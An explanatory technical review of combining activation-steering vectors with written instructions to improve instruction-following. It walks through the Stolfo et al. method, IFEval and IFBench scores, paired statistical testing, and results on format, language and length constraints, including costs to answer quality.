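# Combining activation steering with written instructions

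## How instructions become vectors, and how the combination is tested

Activation steering controls what a language model writes by changing the numbers it computes as it runs. The model represents each token (a word or a piece of one) as a long list of numbers, which each layer of the network revises before the model chooses the next token. To steer the model, a person adds another list of numbers, called a vector, at one of those layers. The prompt and the model's trained weights stay the same. The more familiar way to shape an answer is to write an instruction, such as "reply in German", "use at most three sentences" or "leave out a certain word".

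Activation steering and written instructions can aim at the same result and can be used together, but the combined effect is hard to predict. The steering vector might produce an effect that the instruction alone didn't, or it might spoil an answer that the instruction alone had got right. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) set the pattern for testing this in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*. They used the developers' instruction-tuned versions of four small open models: Phi-3 Mini, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B.

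### Constraints, and why models miss them

Researchers in this field use "instruction" narrowly. Stolfo and colleagues use it to mean a self-contained constraint on one aspect of the output that can be added to almost any request. For example, "Give the answer as valid JSON" (a structured data format) can be added to a question about Lionel Messi or one about tax. The request without the constraint is the base query. Separating the two is useful because a model can answer the question about Messi correctly but not in JSON, and a test of the constraint should measure only whether the output is valid JSON. The constraints Stolfo and colleagues use concern format, length, and the presence or absence of particular words. They count the language of the answer as format because it doesn't change the content.

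Models miss such demands even though they look trivial. One cause is that developers train on a limited set of constraint types. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) found in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* that models that did well on familiar types did far worse on new ones. Another cause is conflict between the constraint and the task. Their example is a tiramisu recipe in which no word may occur twice. Many models write a decent recipe but break the constraint.

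Small changes of wording matter too. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took 48 prompts with a word limit and varied the limit from 50 to 800 in steps of ten. With Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could turn many passes into failures. It is very unlikely that the model lacks the ability at 610 that it has at 600. A modest extra push seems most promising for failures like these, near a threshold.

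Instruction drift is the tendency of a model to follow an instruction at first and lapse later. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured it by giving two copies of a chatbot their own system prompts (standing instructions at the start of the conversation) and letting them talk to each other for eight rounds. At each round, they replaced the latest message with a probe question and had a program score the reply, for instance by the probability that it was in French. Across 200 such conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its own system prompt and even began to adopt the other chatbot's.

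They suspected the attention mechanism, by which a model weighs earlier tokens when producing the next one. In the smaller LLaMA2-7B, the share of attention that went to the system prompt dropped sharply from one turn to the next but stayed nearly constant within a turn. Stolfo and colleagues cite the drift result as their reason for adding the steering vector at every token position, because models stray as they generate more text. But their tests involve single answers, and attention to the system prompt barely changed within a turn. The case for drift inside one reply is therefore weaker than the citation suggests, though lapses in a long answer may have other causes.

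The evidence on how compliance changes across turns has since become mixed. According to *SEIF* (2026), every leading model failed more often with each added turn on Multi-IF, a benchmark of 4,501 three-turn conversations in eight languages. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift levels off and that reminders of the goal reduce it. *ComplexIF* (2026) found no effect of conversation length between four and ten user turns, with an estimated gain of 0.53 percentage points per turn (standard error 0.46). An early decline followed by a plateau would fit most of these results. It fits less well with another finding in *ComplexIF*, that compliance shows no consistent decline with the number of turns since the user stated the constraint.

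### From paired prompts to a direction

An instruction's vector comes from comparing the model's residual streams with and without the instruction. The residual stream is a list of numbers that a transformer keeps for each token, and every layer reads it and adds to it. Running the model on "List some facts about Lionel Messi" and then on the same request with a demand for valid JSON at the end produces two residual streams that differ, partly because of the demand and partly because of details specific to this request. The vector is the average of such differences over many base queries, which should largely cancel the effects of those details.

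Let $\mathbf{x}_{i,l}$ be the residual stream at layer $l$ for the $i$-th base query, and $\mathbf{x}^{+}_{i,l}$ the residual stream for the same query with the instruction. Stolfo and colleagues take both at the last token of the input, where the model has processed the whole prompt and is about to begin its answer. With $N$ pairs, the steering direction is

$$\mathbf{u}_l = \frac{\mathbf{v}_l}{\lVert \mathbf{v}_l \rVert}, \qquad \mathbf{v}_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\mathbf{x}^{+}_{i,l} - \mathbf{x}_{i,l}\right).$$

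The vector $\mathbf{v}_l$ is the difference in means. Dividing it by its length gives a unit vector, so the steering strength can be set separately from the direction.

The experimenters built the pairs from prompts in IFEval, a benchmark described below. IFEval does not separate the constraint from the rest of the request, so they had GPT-4o, a larger commercial model, remove the constraints and write new combinations of query and constraint. This gave about 450 examples for each format instruction, which they used both to compute the vector and to choose the layer. For brevity instructions, they used 50 base queries with phrases such as "Be concise", and for each particular word they used 20. They removed from the format examples any combination of query and instruction that occurred in the test set.

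The average includes prompts on which the model would go on to ignore the instruction, so $\mathbf{u}_l$ captures the model's state after it has been asked for JSON, which may differ from its state when it is about to produce JSON. The authors acknowledge this weakness and suggest filtering out the failures, which would require checking every answer first.

### How hard to push

For format constraints the strength $c$ follows from a second formula. Write $\mathbf{x}'_l$ for the residual stream at the token the model is now processing. Its projection on the direction, $\mathbf{x}'^{\mathrm T}_l\mathbf{u}_l$, is a single number that measures how far the current state already lies along the direction. The target $\bar z$ is the average of that number over the prompts that contained the instruction:

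$$c = \bar z - \mathbf{x}'^{\mathrm T}_l\mathbf{u}_l, \qquad \bar z = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{x}^{+\mathrm T}_{i,l}\mathbf{u}_l .$$

The model then continues from $\mathbf{x}'_l + c\,\mathbf{u}_l$. Because $\mathbf{u}_l$ has length one, adding $c\,\mathbf{u}_l$ changes the projection onto $\mathbf{u}_l$ by $c$, which brings it to $\bar z$. The part of the residual stream orthogonal to $\mathbf{u}_l$ does not change.

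Some invented numbers show what this means for a prompt that already contains the instruction. Suppose the mean $\bar z$ is 30. A token with a projection of 12, perhaps because the prompt doesn't ask for the format, receives a push of 18. A token that the written instruction has already raised to 27 receives only 3. A token at 35 gets $c = -5$, which pulls it back to the mean. The added vector therefore shrinks as the written instruction takes effect, so the two effects do not simply add up. The negative case may be a problem, because steering would undo part of the instruction's effect on a prompt where it had worked unusually well. This is one conceivable way for steering to break an answer that was fine without it.

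With a constant strength of $c = 18$, by contrast, the token at 27 would land at 45, far above the values typical of prompts with the instruction. Stolfo and colleagues do use constants for length, setting $c$ by hand, and for single words they try several values around the average that the formula yields. Later methods learn a rule for the strength. In their appendix on limitations, Stolfo and colleagues call the steering weight "fixed" throughout generation, which seems inconsistent with a formula that depends on the current token. They most likely mean that the target is fixed and the strength varies.

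The experimenters compute the target from the last token of the prompt but impose it at every position, including tokens deep inside the answer. This assumes that the projection should stay the same throughout, but a model halfway through a valid JSON object may have a different projection from a model about to start one.

They steer at one layer, which they choose by trial. For each candidate layer, they generate answers to held-out prompts and count how many satisfy the constraint, discarding any layer whose outputs have suspiciously low perplexity. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, here the old and small GPT-2, and a very low value usually means that the output repeats itself. They pick the most accurate remaining layer, or the earliest if there is a tie. They choose separately for prompts with and without the written instruction, and if no layer beats the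 unsteered model, they do not steer for that constraint. Some prompts in the "text plus vector" condition therefore received no vector, so comparing them with text alone cannot show a gain or a loss.

### The four conditions

Two switches, the written instruction and the vector, give four conditions.

| | No vector | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| **No written instruction** | Neither: compliance by accident | Vector only |
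| **Written instruction** | Text only | Both |

The top row tests substitution, or whether the vector can replace the written instruction. Its baseline is above zero because an answer may happen to contain no commas or be in lower case. About one answer in ten passed this way in the format tests of Stolfo and colleagues. The bottom row tests reinforcement, or whether adding the vector to a written instruction raises compliance. Success in the top row does not imply success in the bottom one. A vector made by contrasting prompts with and without an instruction might contain only what the instruction itself puts into the residual stream, in which case adding the vector to the instruction would not help.

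Reinforcement is the difference between two success rates, so it doesn't show what happened on individual prompts. A prompt is a rescue if the written instruction fails alone but succeeds when combined with the vector, and a breakage if the instruction succeeds alone but the combination fails. The invented figures below describe two vectors, each tested on the same 200 prompts.

| | Vector A | Vector B |
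|---|---|---|
| Passes with text only and with both | 118 | 80 |
| Rescued | 22 | 60 |
| Broken | 2 | 40 |
| Fails with text only and with both | 58 | 20 |
| **Compliance, text only** | 60% | 60% |
| **Compliance, both** | 70% | 70% |

Vector A does almost no harm, while B ruins a third of the answers that were right before, although the two look equally good from the last two rows alone. B is therefore a poor choice for a user whose prompts already work. It would be much more valuable than A to someone who could detect failures and switch the vector on only then, because it offers 60 rescues against A's 22.

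McNemar's test, an old statistical test for paired yes-or-no results, draws on just the rescued and the broken prompts. Prompts with the same outcome in both conditions carry no information about which condition is better, so the test leaves them out. If the vector made no difference on balance, a changed prompt would be as likely to be a rescue as a breakage, like the toss of a fair coin. With $r$ rescues and $b$ breakages the usual statistic is

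$$\chi^2 = \frac{(r-b)^2}{r+b}.$$

Vector A scores $20^2/24 \approx 16.7$ and vector B scores $20^2/100 = 4.0$. The threshold for $p < 0.01$, the level that Stolfo and colleagues mark with an asterisk, is about 6.6, so the same ten-point gain is significant at that level for A but not for B. An asterisk doesn't show how many breakages occurred, because a result with many breakages can still be significant if there are enough rescues. A small gain can also be significant. Eight rescues with no breakages are enough, which is about five percentage points on the 163 prompts of their format test.

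In these comparisons, the models decode greedily, always taking the most probable next token. Each prompt therefore has one answer per condition, and a change in outcome cannot come from random sampling.

### IFEval

Counting passes and failures requires a trusted checker. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023), Zhou, Lu and colleagues built a benchmark, IFEval, using only demands that a short program can verify, such as the number of bullet points, and not ones like whether an answer is funny. It has 541 prompts and 25 types of constraint, including forbidden words, number of sentences, language of the response, JSON, all capitals, and no commas. Most prompts began as a base request with one to three constraints added at the end. They then used a language model to filter out illogical combinations, had a model rephrase the rest for variety, and edited the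 results by hand. *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports that IFEval has 834 separate constraints in total.

There are four scores, one for each combination of level (prompt or instruction) and check (strict or loose). At the prompt level, an answer passes only if it meets every constraint in the prompt; at the instruction level, each constraint counts separately. Strict scoring checks the answer as it stands. Loose scoring also checks it without the asterisks for bold or italics, without its first line, without its last line, and with every combination of these removals. It counts a constraint as met if any of the eight versions, including the original, meets it. An email that must end with a set postscript fails the strict check but passes the loose one if the model put the postscript in bold. Loose scoring may also pass an answer that exceeds its word limit,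 because removing a line can bring it under the limit. Stolfo and colleagues report loose scores for format.

In 2023 GPT-4 scored 76.9% on IFEval at the strict prompt level and 85.4% at the loose instruction level. Dong and colleagues have since measured GPT-5 at 95.9%, which leaves little room for improvement. The table compares recent IFEval results with those on IFBench, which Pyatkin and colleagues built as a harder successor. The figures come from *STAIF* (2026), from Alibaba Cloud, and from the model page of Qwen, Alibaba's own family of models.

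| Model | IFEval | IFBench | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 87.8 | 38.7 | *STAIF* |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.8 | 75.4 | Alibaba Cloud |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5 | 70.4 | Alibaba Cloud |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 90.9 | 58.0 | Alibaba Cloud |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.5 | 64.5 | Qwen |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.8 | 59.2 | Qwen |

Differences of a few points between sources mean little, since the lowest and highest of the four IFEval scores for GPT-4.1 alone are 5.4 points apart. The last two rows matter most. Models of the size used in steering studies now pass about nine in ten IFEval tests with the written instruction alone, whereas the four models tested by Stolfo and colleagues ranged from 60% to 90% on the format subset. Anyone repeating the 2024 experiments on a 2026 model would therefore find few IFEval failures for steering to fix and many successes it could break.

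Models that score well on instruction-following benchmarks can still fail to follow instructions reliably. Dong and colleagues wrote ten close variants of each IFEval prompt and measured how often a model gets all ten right. GPT-5's score fell by 18.3% relative to its ordinary accuracy, and Qwen3-0.6B's fell by 61.8%. IFBench instead tests 58 new types of constraint, such as writing two statements for every question, attached to 300 prompts from real conversations. In 2025, leading models scored below 50% on it. In May 2026, Ai2, the institute behind IFBench, listed GPT-5.5 at 75.9% and the leading Claude models between 54% and 59%. Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, an independent leaderboard, ranks Grok 4.3 first at 83.3%.

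Newer tests are harder or broader. *ComplexIF* ran seven open models on both its own multi-turn tasks and IFBench, and their multi-turn scores were only 46 to 67% of their IFBench scores. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) asks for whole documents and applies most constraints to single sections. GPT-5.5 averages 0.96 out of 1 when each constraint applies to a section and 0.71 when the constraints apply to the entire text, as they do in IFEval and IFBench. IFEval results can show whether a vector helps with commas and capitals, but not whether it would help with any of these harder demands.

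### Measuring the quality of the answer

An automatic check for commas will pass a page of gibberish if it contains no commas. *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a degenerate strategy that only satisfies some of the formatting demands scores 17.55 on IFEval, close to GPT-2's 19.72. When Pyatkin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with rewards for passing constraint checks, its IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2, but its score on AlpacaEval, which rates the general quality of answers, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Steering can also improve compliance while making answers worse, perhaps more directly, since strong steering can make a model repeat the characters that go with the constraint and write little else.

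Stolfo and colleagues therefore score quality separately from compliance. For each base query, GPT-4o writes up to five yes-or-no questions that a good answer should satisfy. For a query about Martin Van Buren's presidency, one question is whether the essay gives the political and economic context. GPT-4o answers these questions for each response, with "not applicable" as a third option, and the share of yeses is the quality score. They run the procedure three times and average the scores. They don't show GPT-4o the constraint, so a response gets no credit for obeying it.

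Constraints lower the quality of answers whether they reach the model as text or as vectors. Three sentences on Van Buren, for example, will cover less than thirty. The experimenters therefore also measure how far quality falls when they add only the written instruction, and they compare the losses under steering with that fall. This is a sensible control, but it compares averages, which can hide a handful of ruined answers. The experimenters did find some outputs with nonsense tokens or endless repetition. If such an output contains no commas, the checker counts it as following the instruction to avoid them, and on a prompt where the text alone had failed, it would be counted as a failure that steering fixed.

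## Format and language constraints

Stolfo and colleagues first tried their vectors on 163 IFEval prompts about the form of the answer, using Phi-3 Mini, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. Some prompts constrain layout, casing, punctuation or fixed wording, with twelve types of constraint in all, and the rest ask for an answer in a particular language. They computed one vector for each constraint type and one for each of 19 languages. But Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, reran the experiment with the original code and found that only 14 languages had both training and test prompts.

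Before steering, Stolfo and colleagues checked whether Phi-3's residual stream at the last input token reflects the instruction. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Vectors for unrelated queries were more similar when both queries included an instruction to use quotation marks than when neither had an instruction, as expected if the stream reflects the instruction. The effect was even larger for an instruction to use Urdu. Two unrelated queries with that instruction had more similar vectors than the same query with and without it, so the language affected the vector at that token more than the topic did.

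They also multiplied each vector by the matrix that converts the final residual stream into a score for every token, which gives a list of the tokens that the vector promotes. The JSON vector promotes opening brackets and the word "json", and the German vector promotes German words such as "die" and "im". The Urdu vector promotes "Islam" and "Pakistan", which relate to places where people speak Urdu but are not Urdu words. Such a list doesn't necessarily mean that the vector will steer the topic instead of the language. The list for lowercase begins with "lower" and "lowest", which describe the instruction without helping the model follow it, yet lowercase was one of the constraints that steering handled best. The lists show that the vectors are related to their instructions, but they are little help in predicting how well the vectors will work.

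### Choosing a layer, or none

Stolfo and colleagues searched for the best layer using only eight held-out prompts for each of the twelve format types. One changed answer therefore moves the score by 12.5 percentage points, and comparing many layers makes it more likely that one scores best by chance. The chosen layers look erratic. For lowercase with the written instruction present, they chose layer 30 in Phi-3 and layer 6 in Mistral, although both models have 32 layers.

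The perplexity check, which is meant to catch repetitive outputs, rules out a layer if even one output has a perplexity below 2.5. For "multiple sections" in Phi-3, it ruled out the layer with the best compliance, which also produced many degenerate answers. But the experimenters cut the validation answers off at 384 tokens and let the test answers run to 2,048, so an answer that starts to repeat itself after the cutoff would pass the check.

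The table below counts, for each format constraint, how many of the four models had a layer at which steering improved the validation score.

| Constraint | Vector only | Text and vector |
|---|---|---|
| All capitals | 4 | 4 |
| All lowercase | 4 | 3 |
| Some words in capitals | 4 | 3 |
| No commas | 4 | 3 |
| Number of bullet points | 4 | 3 |
| Highlighted sections | 4 | 3 |
| Answer in quotation marks | 3 | 3 |
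| JSON | 1 | 3 |
| Multiple sections | 0 | 3 |
| Set closing phrase | 0 | 3 |
| Title in angle brackets | 1 | 0 |
| One of three fixed answers | 0 | 0 |

With the written instruction present, Phi-3 received a vector for ten of the twelve types, Gemma 2 2B for eight, Mistral for seven and Gemma 2 9B for six.

### Compliance in the four conditions

Heyman and Vandeputte list the percentage compliance rates that Stolfo and colleagues reported alongside those from their own reproduction. In the columns with a vector, the reported rate comes first and the reproduced rate second.

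| Model | Neither | Vector only | Text only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 11.9 | 30.1 / 29.0 | 72.5 | 78.6 / 81.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.6 | 30.1 / 39.1 | 66.8 | 76.1 / 79.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.8 | 14.1 / 19.8 | 61.8 | 63.7 / 62.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.4 | 28.9 / 30.8 | 85.7 | 86.6 / 88.7 |

These are macro-averages. Heyman and Vandeputte compute compliance for each type of instruction and then average over the types, so a type with two test prompts counts as much as one with twenty. Their list of layers has a separate entry for each language. If the average does too, languages make up 14 of its 26 entries. McNemar's test counts individual prompts, so its result could conflict with a macro-average.

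The vector is a poor substitute for the written instruction. It raises compliance to about 30% in three of the models, less than half of what the written instruction achieves in any of them. The reproduction also differs from the original by nine points for Gemma 2 2B, despite using the same code and no random sampling, so small differences are weak evidence.

Adding the steering vector to the written instruction clearly helps two models, Phi-3 (a gain of 6.1 points reported, 9.2 reproduced) and Gemma 2 2B (9.3 reported, 12.2 reproduced). The gains are smaller for Gemma 2 9B (0.9 reported, 3.0 reproduced) and Mistral (1.9 reported, 0.7 reproduced).

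The two small gains probably have different causes. Gemma 2 9B already follows the written instructions 86% of the time, so it has few failures left to fix. In the reproduced figures, steering reduces them by about a fifth, compared with about a third in Phi-3 and Gemma 2 2B. Mistral has the most failures of the four models, and steering removes almost none. Its vectors are also the weakest when used alone. The learned interventions that Heyman and Vandeputte propose raise Mistral far above its text-only score, so the problem more likely lies in the vectors or the choice of layers than in the model itself.

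Five of the twelve types take an argument, such as the number of sections or the exact closing phrase. Stolfo and colleagues compute one vector for all values of the argument, so the vector for sections averages over prompts that want two and prompts that want six. It may well encode sections in general, but this wouldn't help a model that has written five sections and needs six. Heyman and Vandeputte repeated the comparison without these five types, and the gain from adding the vector to the text rose in every model:

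| Model | Text only | Both | Gain | Gain with all types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 67.6 | 79.3 | 11.7 | 9.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 67.8 | 88.0 | 20.2 | 12.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 63.4 | 65.2 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.4 | 90.0 | 4.6 | 3.0 |

### Which constraints gain

Casing constraints gained the most from steering. In Phi-3 and Gemma 2 2B, steering towards all capitals or all lowercase with no instruction in the prompt produced higher compliance than the written instruction alone. Steering suits casing because the constraint applies in the same way at every token, and steering makes the same kind of correction at every token. A written instruction to use capitals has to keep its influence over hundreds of tokens that would normally be in lowercase.

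JSON requires different things at different points in the answer. Without the written instruction, the JSON vector helped at some layer only in Mistral. With the instruction, it helped in the other three models. The pattern was clearer for "Multiple sections", where no model had a useful layer without the instruction and three models had one with it.

IFEval's "end checker" instruction, which requires a set closing phrase, shows why this can happen. One prompt may require the answer to end with "Hope you agree with me" and another with "Is there anything else I can help you with?". A vector averaged over many such prompts doesn't contain the phrase that a particular prompt requires, so it couldn't work without the written instruction, and it didn't help at any layer in any model. When the prompt includes the phrase, the vector could still make the model more likely to end with a phrase from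 the prompt, and the search found a useful layer in Phi-3, Gemma 2 2B and Mistral. So a vector that can't replace an instruction may still reinforce it, though eight validation prompts provide only weak evidence for this.

Steering barely helped the model put titles in double angle brackets or answer questions with one of three set sentences, such as "My answer is yes." The written instruction alone worked almost every time for both, which left little to improve. Without the written instruction there was much more to improve, but the vectors sometimes pushed the model so strongly towards the instruction's tokens that it wrote strings like "<<<". Only Gemma 2 9B had a layer at which the title vector helped.

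### Why some vectors are weak

The steering direction is an average of many differences, so it represents them well only if they are alike. Stolfo and colleagues plotted the individual differences for Phi-3 at layer 20 with t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional points on a plane and is designed to keep near neighbours together. The differences for "no commas", lowercase, JSON, titles and quotation marks formed tight clusters, while those for the closing phrase and the three fixed answers were scattered.

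The formulas of the method imply that scattered differences also lead to a weaker push. Write $\mathbf{d}_i = \mathbf{x}^{+}_{i,l} - \mathbf{x}_{i,l}$ for the difference that the instruction makes to base query $i$, and $\theta_i$ for the angle between $\mathbf{d}_i$ and the steering direction $\mathbf{u}_l$. The strength $c$ is the gap between the target projection and the current one. Averaged over the base queries without the instruction, at the last token of the input, it comes to

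$$\bar c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{d}_i^{\mathrm T}\mathbf{u}_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert\mathbf{d}_i\rVert\cos\theta_i = \lVert\mathbf{v}_l\rVert .$$

Suppose every difference has length 50. The mean push is 45 if the differences all lie close to the average direction, with a cosine of 0.9, but only 10 if they are scattered, with a cosine of 0.2. Raising the strength by hand would make the push longer, but its direction would still match each prompt poorly.

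Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested whether steering is weaker when the activation differences used to build the vector are more scattered. They used Llama2-7B-Chat and 36 multiple-choice datasets about a chatbot's personality and attitudes. Each question has one answer that shows a given behaviour and one that doesn't. To get the vector, they subtracted the activations for the second answer from those for the first and averaged the differences over 250 questions. They then measured how much steering widened the gap between the model's scores for the two answers on 500 other questions. Datasets whose individual differences pointed in the same direction as the vector had larger effects and fewer questions on which steering had the opposite of the intended effect.

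Steering made the desired answer less likely on about a third of all questions, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% between datasets. The top answer didn't necessarily change on those questions, because the desired answer can become less likely and still rank first. But the results show that a vector with a positive average effect can push many individual prompts in the wrong direction, which could make the model violate a constraint it had only just satisfied.

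Braun and colleagues also built the vectors in seven ways, varying whether the prompts contained an instruction, worked examples or the answer itself. The vectors often pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, yet they steered about equally well. Steering success depended on the dataset instead. If this carries over to format constraints, rewriting the training prompts would not fix the closing-phrase vector. That is uncertain, because the study covers one older model and looks only at the choice between two answers. The format results also include exceptions. In Phi-3, the differences for JSON and for titles cluster tightly, but neither vector helped without the written instruction. Agreement among the differences seems to be necessary but not sufficient for a strong vector.

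### Answers in the wrong language

Steering towards a language was usually turned off when the prompt named that language. Across the 76 combinations of the four models and 19 languages, the search found a useful layer for 46 when the prompt didn't name the language and for 21 when it did. No model received a steering vector for German, Italian or Russian when the prompt asked for that language. Stolfo and colleagues explain that the models usually obeyed such requests anyway.

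This is convincing for German but less so for languages that small models write badly. Without the written instruction, none of the four models had a layer at which the Punjabi or Gujarati vector helped. The models rarely answer English questions in these languages without being told to, so the vector must have failed or the model couldn't write the language. With the instruction, the lack of such a layer could mean the same thing, or that the model already complied without the vector.

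The 2024 experiment gave its vectors an easy opponent in any case, because its prompts are in English. Sterz, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *ReCoVeR the Target Language*, studied harder cases on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 2B. Asked in French to explain in German why a helium balloon rises, Llama explains it in French. Their vector does not come from instructions. They ran the models on the same sentences translated into many languages, averaged the activations for each language, and subtracted the average over all languages, which leaves a vector $\mathbf{r}$ for each. To obtain a German answer to a French question they add

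$$\alpha\,\frac{\mathbf{r}_{\text{German}} - \mathbf{r}_{\text{French}}}{\lVert \mathbf{r}_{\text{German}} - \mathbf{r}_{\text{French}}\rVert}$$

at every layer, where $\alpha$ is the strength. The subtraction pushes the model away from the language of the question as well as towards the one requested.

Every prompt in their main cross-language test states which language the answer should be in, so the test compares a written instruction alone with the same instruction plus a steering vector. The figures are the percentage of lines in the requested language.

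| Model | English prompts, text only | English prompts, both | Other prompts, text only | Other prompts, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.0 | 97.9 | 33.1 | 93.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92.3 | 95.2 | 58.0 | 88.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 81.8 | 94.5 | 35.7 | 76.1 |

With English prompts, the gains are similar to those for format. When the question is in a language such as German, Turkish or Chinese, models often fail to follow the written instruction, and adding the vector corrects most of these failures. Llama's gain of 60.6 points is far larger than any gain in the format experiment. Sterz and colleagues also ran an earlier steering method for comparison, which left Llama at 33.4%. That method was designed to stop models from defaulting to English, but in these tests they tend to default to the language of the question. The size of the effect therefore depends on whether the vector counteracts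 the specific tendency that keeps the model from following the instruction.

When the experimenters removed the instruction from the prompt, the vector alone still did better than the written instruction alone in Llama and Gemma. Llama needed a steering strength of only 1, while Qwen needed 2 and Gemma needed 4. In Qwen, leaving the first two layers unsteered caused the largest drops in performance. Stolfo and colleagues steer at one layer, mostly in the middle or later part of the network, so they may have underestimated what a language vector can do.

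*Language Confusion Gate* (2025) reports a finding about Qwen3-8B that may explain why steering works so well here. When the candidates for the next word included a token from another language, that token ranked first 57% of the time, but a token in the correct language was among the top three 99% of the time. A small change in the ranking is therefore usually enough to produce a suitable word. The paper's method blocks tokens from unwanted language families at the output and leaves the activations unchanged.

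Other papers find or scale the language vector differently. *Language steering in latent space to mitigate unintended code-switching* (2025) also starts from translations, but it takes the direction along which they differ most and subtracts each token's projection onto that direction. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) sets the steering strength separately for each case, so that the activation lands in the region typical of the target language. This method resembles the target projection that Stolfo and colleagues use for format.

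Steering that makes a model answer in the requested language more often does not always make it more accurate. Sterz and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it was also in the requested language, and by this measure steering raised Llama's average accuracy on the non-English questions from 16.6% to 25.4%. For answers in Swahili, however, accuracy fell from 22.2% to 13.1%, even though the share of lines in the right language rose from 38.6% to 72.4%. Llama's accuracy on translated exam questions changed by no more than 0.4 points, but those questions only required the model to name an option, so they are a weak test of its prose.

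### What steering costs in quality

For format constraints, Stolfo and colleagues found that adding the vector to the written instruction lowered the quality score slightly in three of the four models. Without the text, steering lowered it somewhat more, by about as much as the written instruction does when there is no vector. Heyman and Vandeputte had GPT-4.1 mini, a commercial model, rate the coherence of each answer from 0 to 100. The ratings for the original method come from their reproduction:

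| Model | Neither | Vector only | Text only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 92.4 | 86.5 | 84.6 | 79.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 94.3 | 88.8 | 88.6 | 84.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 90.5 | 89.8 | 81.5 | 80.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 96.6 | 96.1 | 94.8 | 94.6 |

Phi-3 and Gemma 2 2B, the two models that gained the most in compliance, also lost the most coherence, about five points each, when the vector was added to the written instruction. In these models, the loss from using both is nearly the sum of the losses from using each alone. Phi-3 loses 7.8 points from the instruction alone, 5.9 from the vector alone and 13.1 from both.

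The two teams report different results for Mistral. Stolfo and colleagues saw more bad outputs from Phi-3 and Mistral than from the Gemma models, which they tentatively attribute to Gemma's longer training. In the other team's coherence ratings, Mistral's scores barely drop. One reason for the difference may be that Stolfo and colleagues averaged quality changes only over prompts that received a vector. If the coherence ratings cover all prompts, Mistral's average includes many unsteered answers.

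Stolfo and colleagues show three of the ten Phi-3 answers whose quality fell most. In one, the query is for a story in list format about Wan Wan, the villain of a film, and the model is steered with the vector for capitals. The answer is in capitals, but items 14 and 16 are the same sentence, and item 17 begins to repeat item 15. Its quality score falls from 1 to 0.4. The repetition comes so late that a validation run of 384 tokens might have missed it.

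In the second case, an answer about the thirteen colonies that founded the United States lists ten correctly but adds Kentucky, Missouri and Mississippi, and this factual error lowers the score from 0.8 to 0. The third case is a limerick with the wrong rhyme scheme. The perplexity check would catch neither error, since both texts are fluent. The compliance check also has gaps. For sections, IFEval checks that the headings are present but not that there is any text under them, so the search for a layer can favor a vector that produces empty sections.

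### From instruction-tuned to base models

All the results on format so far come from models trained to follow instructions. A base model, which has only been trained to predict text, follows instructions less reliably. Earlier research had found that instruction tuning changes a model's weights little and that directions found in one version often work in the other. Stolfo and colleagues therefore took format vectors from the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and added them to the base versions.

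Vectors from the tuned models raised compliance in both base models, with and without the written instruction. In the 2B model, they worked better than vectors computed from the base model itself, even though the tuned and base versions received prompts in different formats. The tuned model's vector comes from the marker that opens the assistant's turn, while the base model received its questions in a plain "Q:" and "A:" layout. A conciseness vector from the tuned 9B model also shortened the base model's answers, and shortened them more at greater strength.

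The 2B result suggests that a base model sometimes fails because the written instruction doesn't put it into the right internal state. If the model couldn't act on that state, a vector from another model wouldn't help. The base model's own vector comes from the same inadequate state, which would explain why the borrowed one works better. The evidence comes from two models in one family, each paired with its own tuned version, and the borrowed vector was clearly better only in the smaller one.

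## Length constraints

A length limit contains a number, and the format vectors were already less effective for instructions with numbers, such as "six sections", than for ones like "no commas". A limit can also be any number of words, sentences or lines, and computing a separate vector for each, with one for 130 words and another for 140, would be impractical. Stolfo and colleagues therefore computed two general vectors, one for brevity from phrases such as "The answer should be brief" and one for verbosity from phrases such as "Provide a long answer". The written instruction then has to supply the number. They ran the length tests described here on a single model, Phi-3 Mini.

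### Shorter and longer answers by degrees

A general vector can only work if different length instructions change the residual stream in related ways. To check this, Stolfo and colleagues made a t-SNE plot of the individual activation differences at layer 12 for brevity, verbosity and "answer using n sentences", with n from 1 to 5. The points fall roughly along a line, with brevity at one end and the longer targets at the other, which supports a shared direction for length. But the differences for three, four and five sentences cluster together, so they may contain little information about the exact number of sentences.

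The experimenters then varied the strength $c$ by hand, with no length instruction in the prompt. One prompt asked for a movie plot involving a dream, fist fighting and a superpower:

| Strength $c$ | Sentences | Words | Words per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 324 | 21.6 |
| 5 | 9 | 228 | 25.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 203 | 20.3 |
| 20 | 3 | 81 | 27.0 |
| 40 | 1 | 23 | 23.0 |

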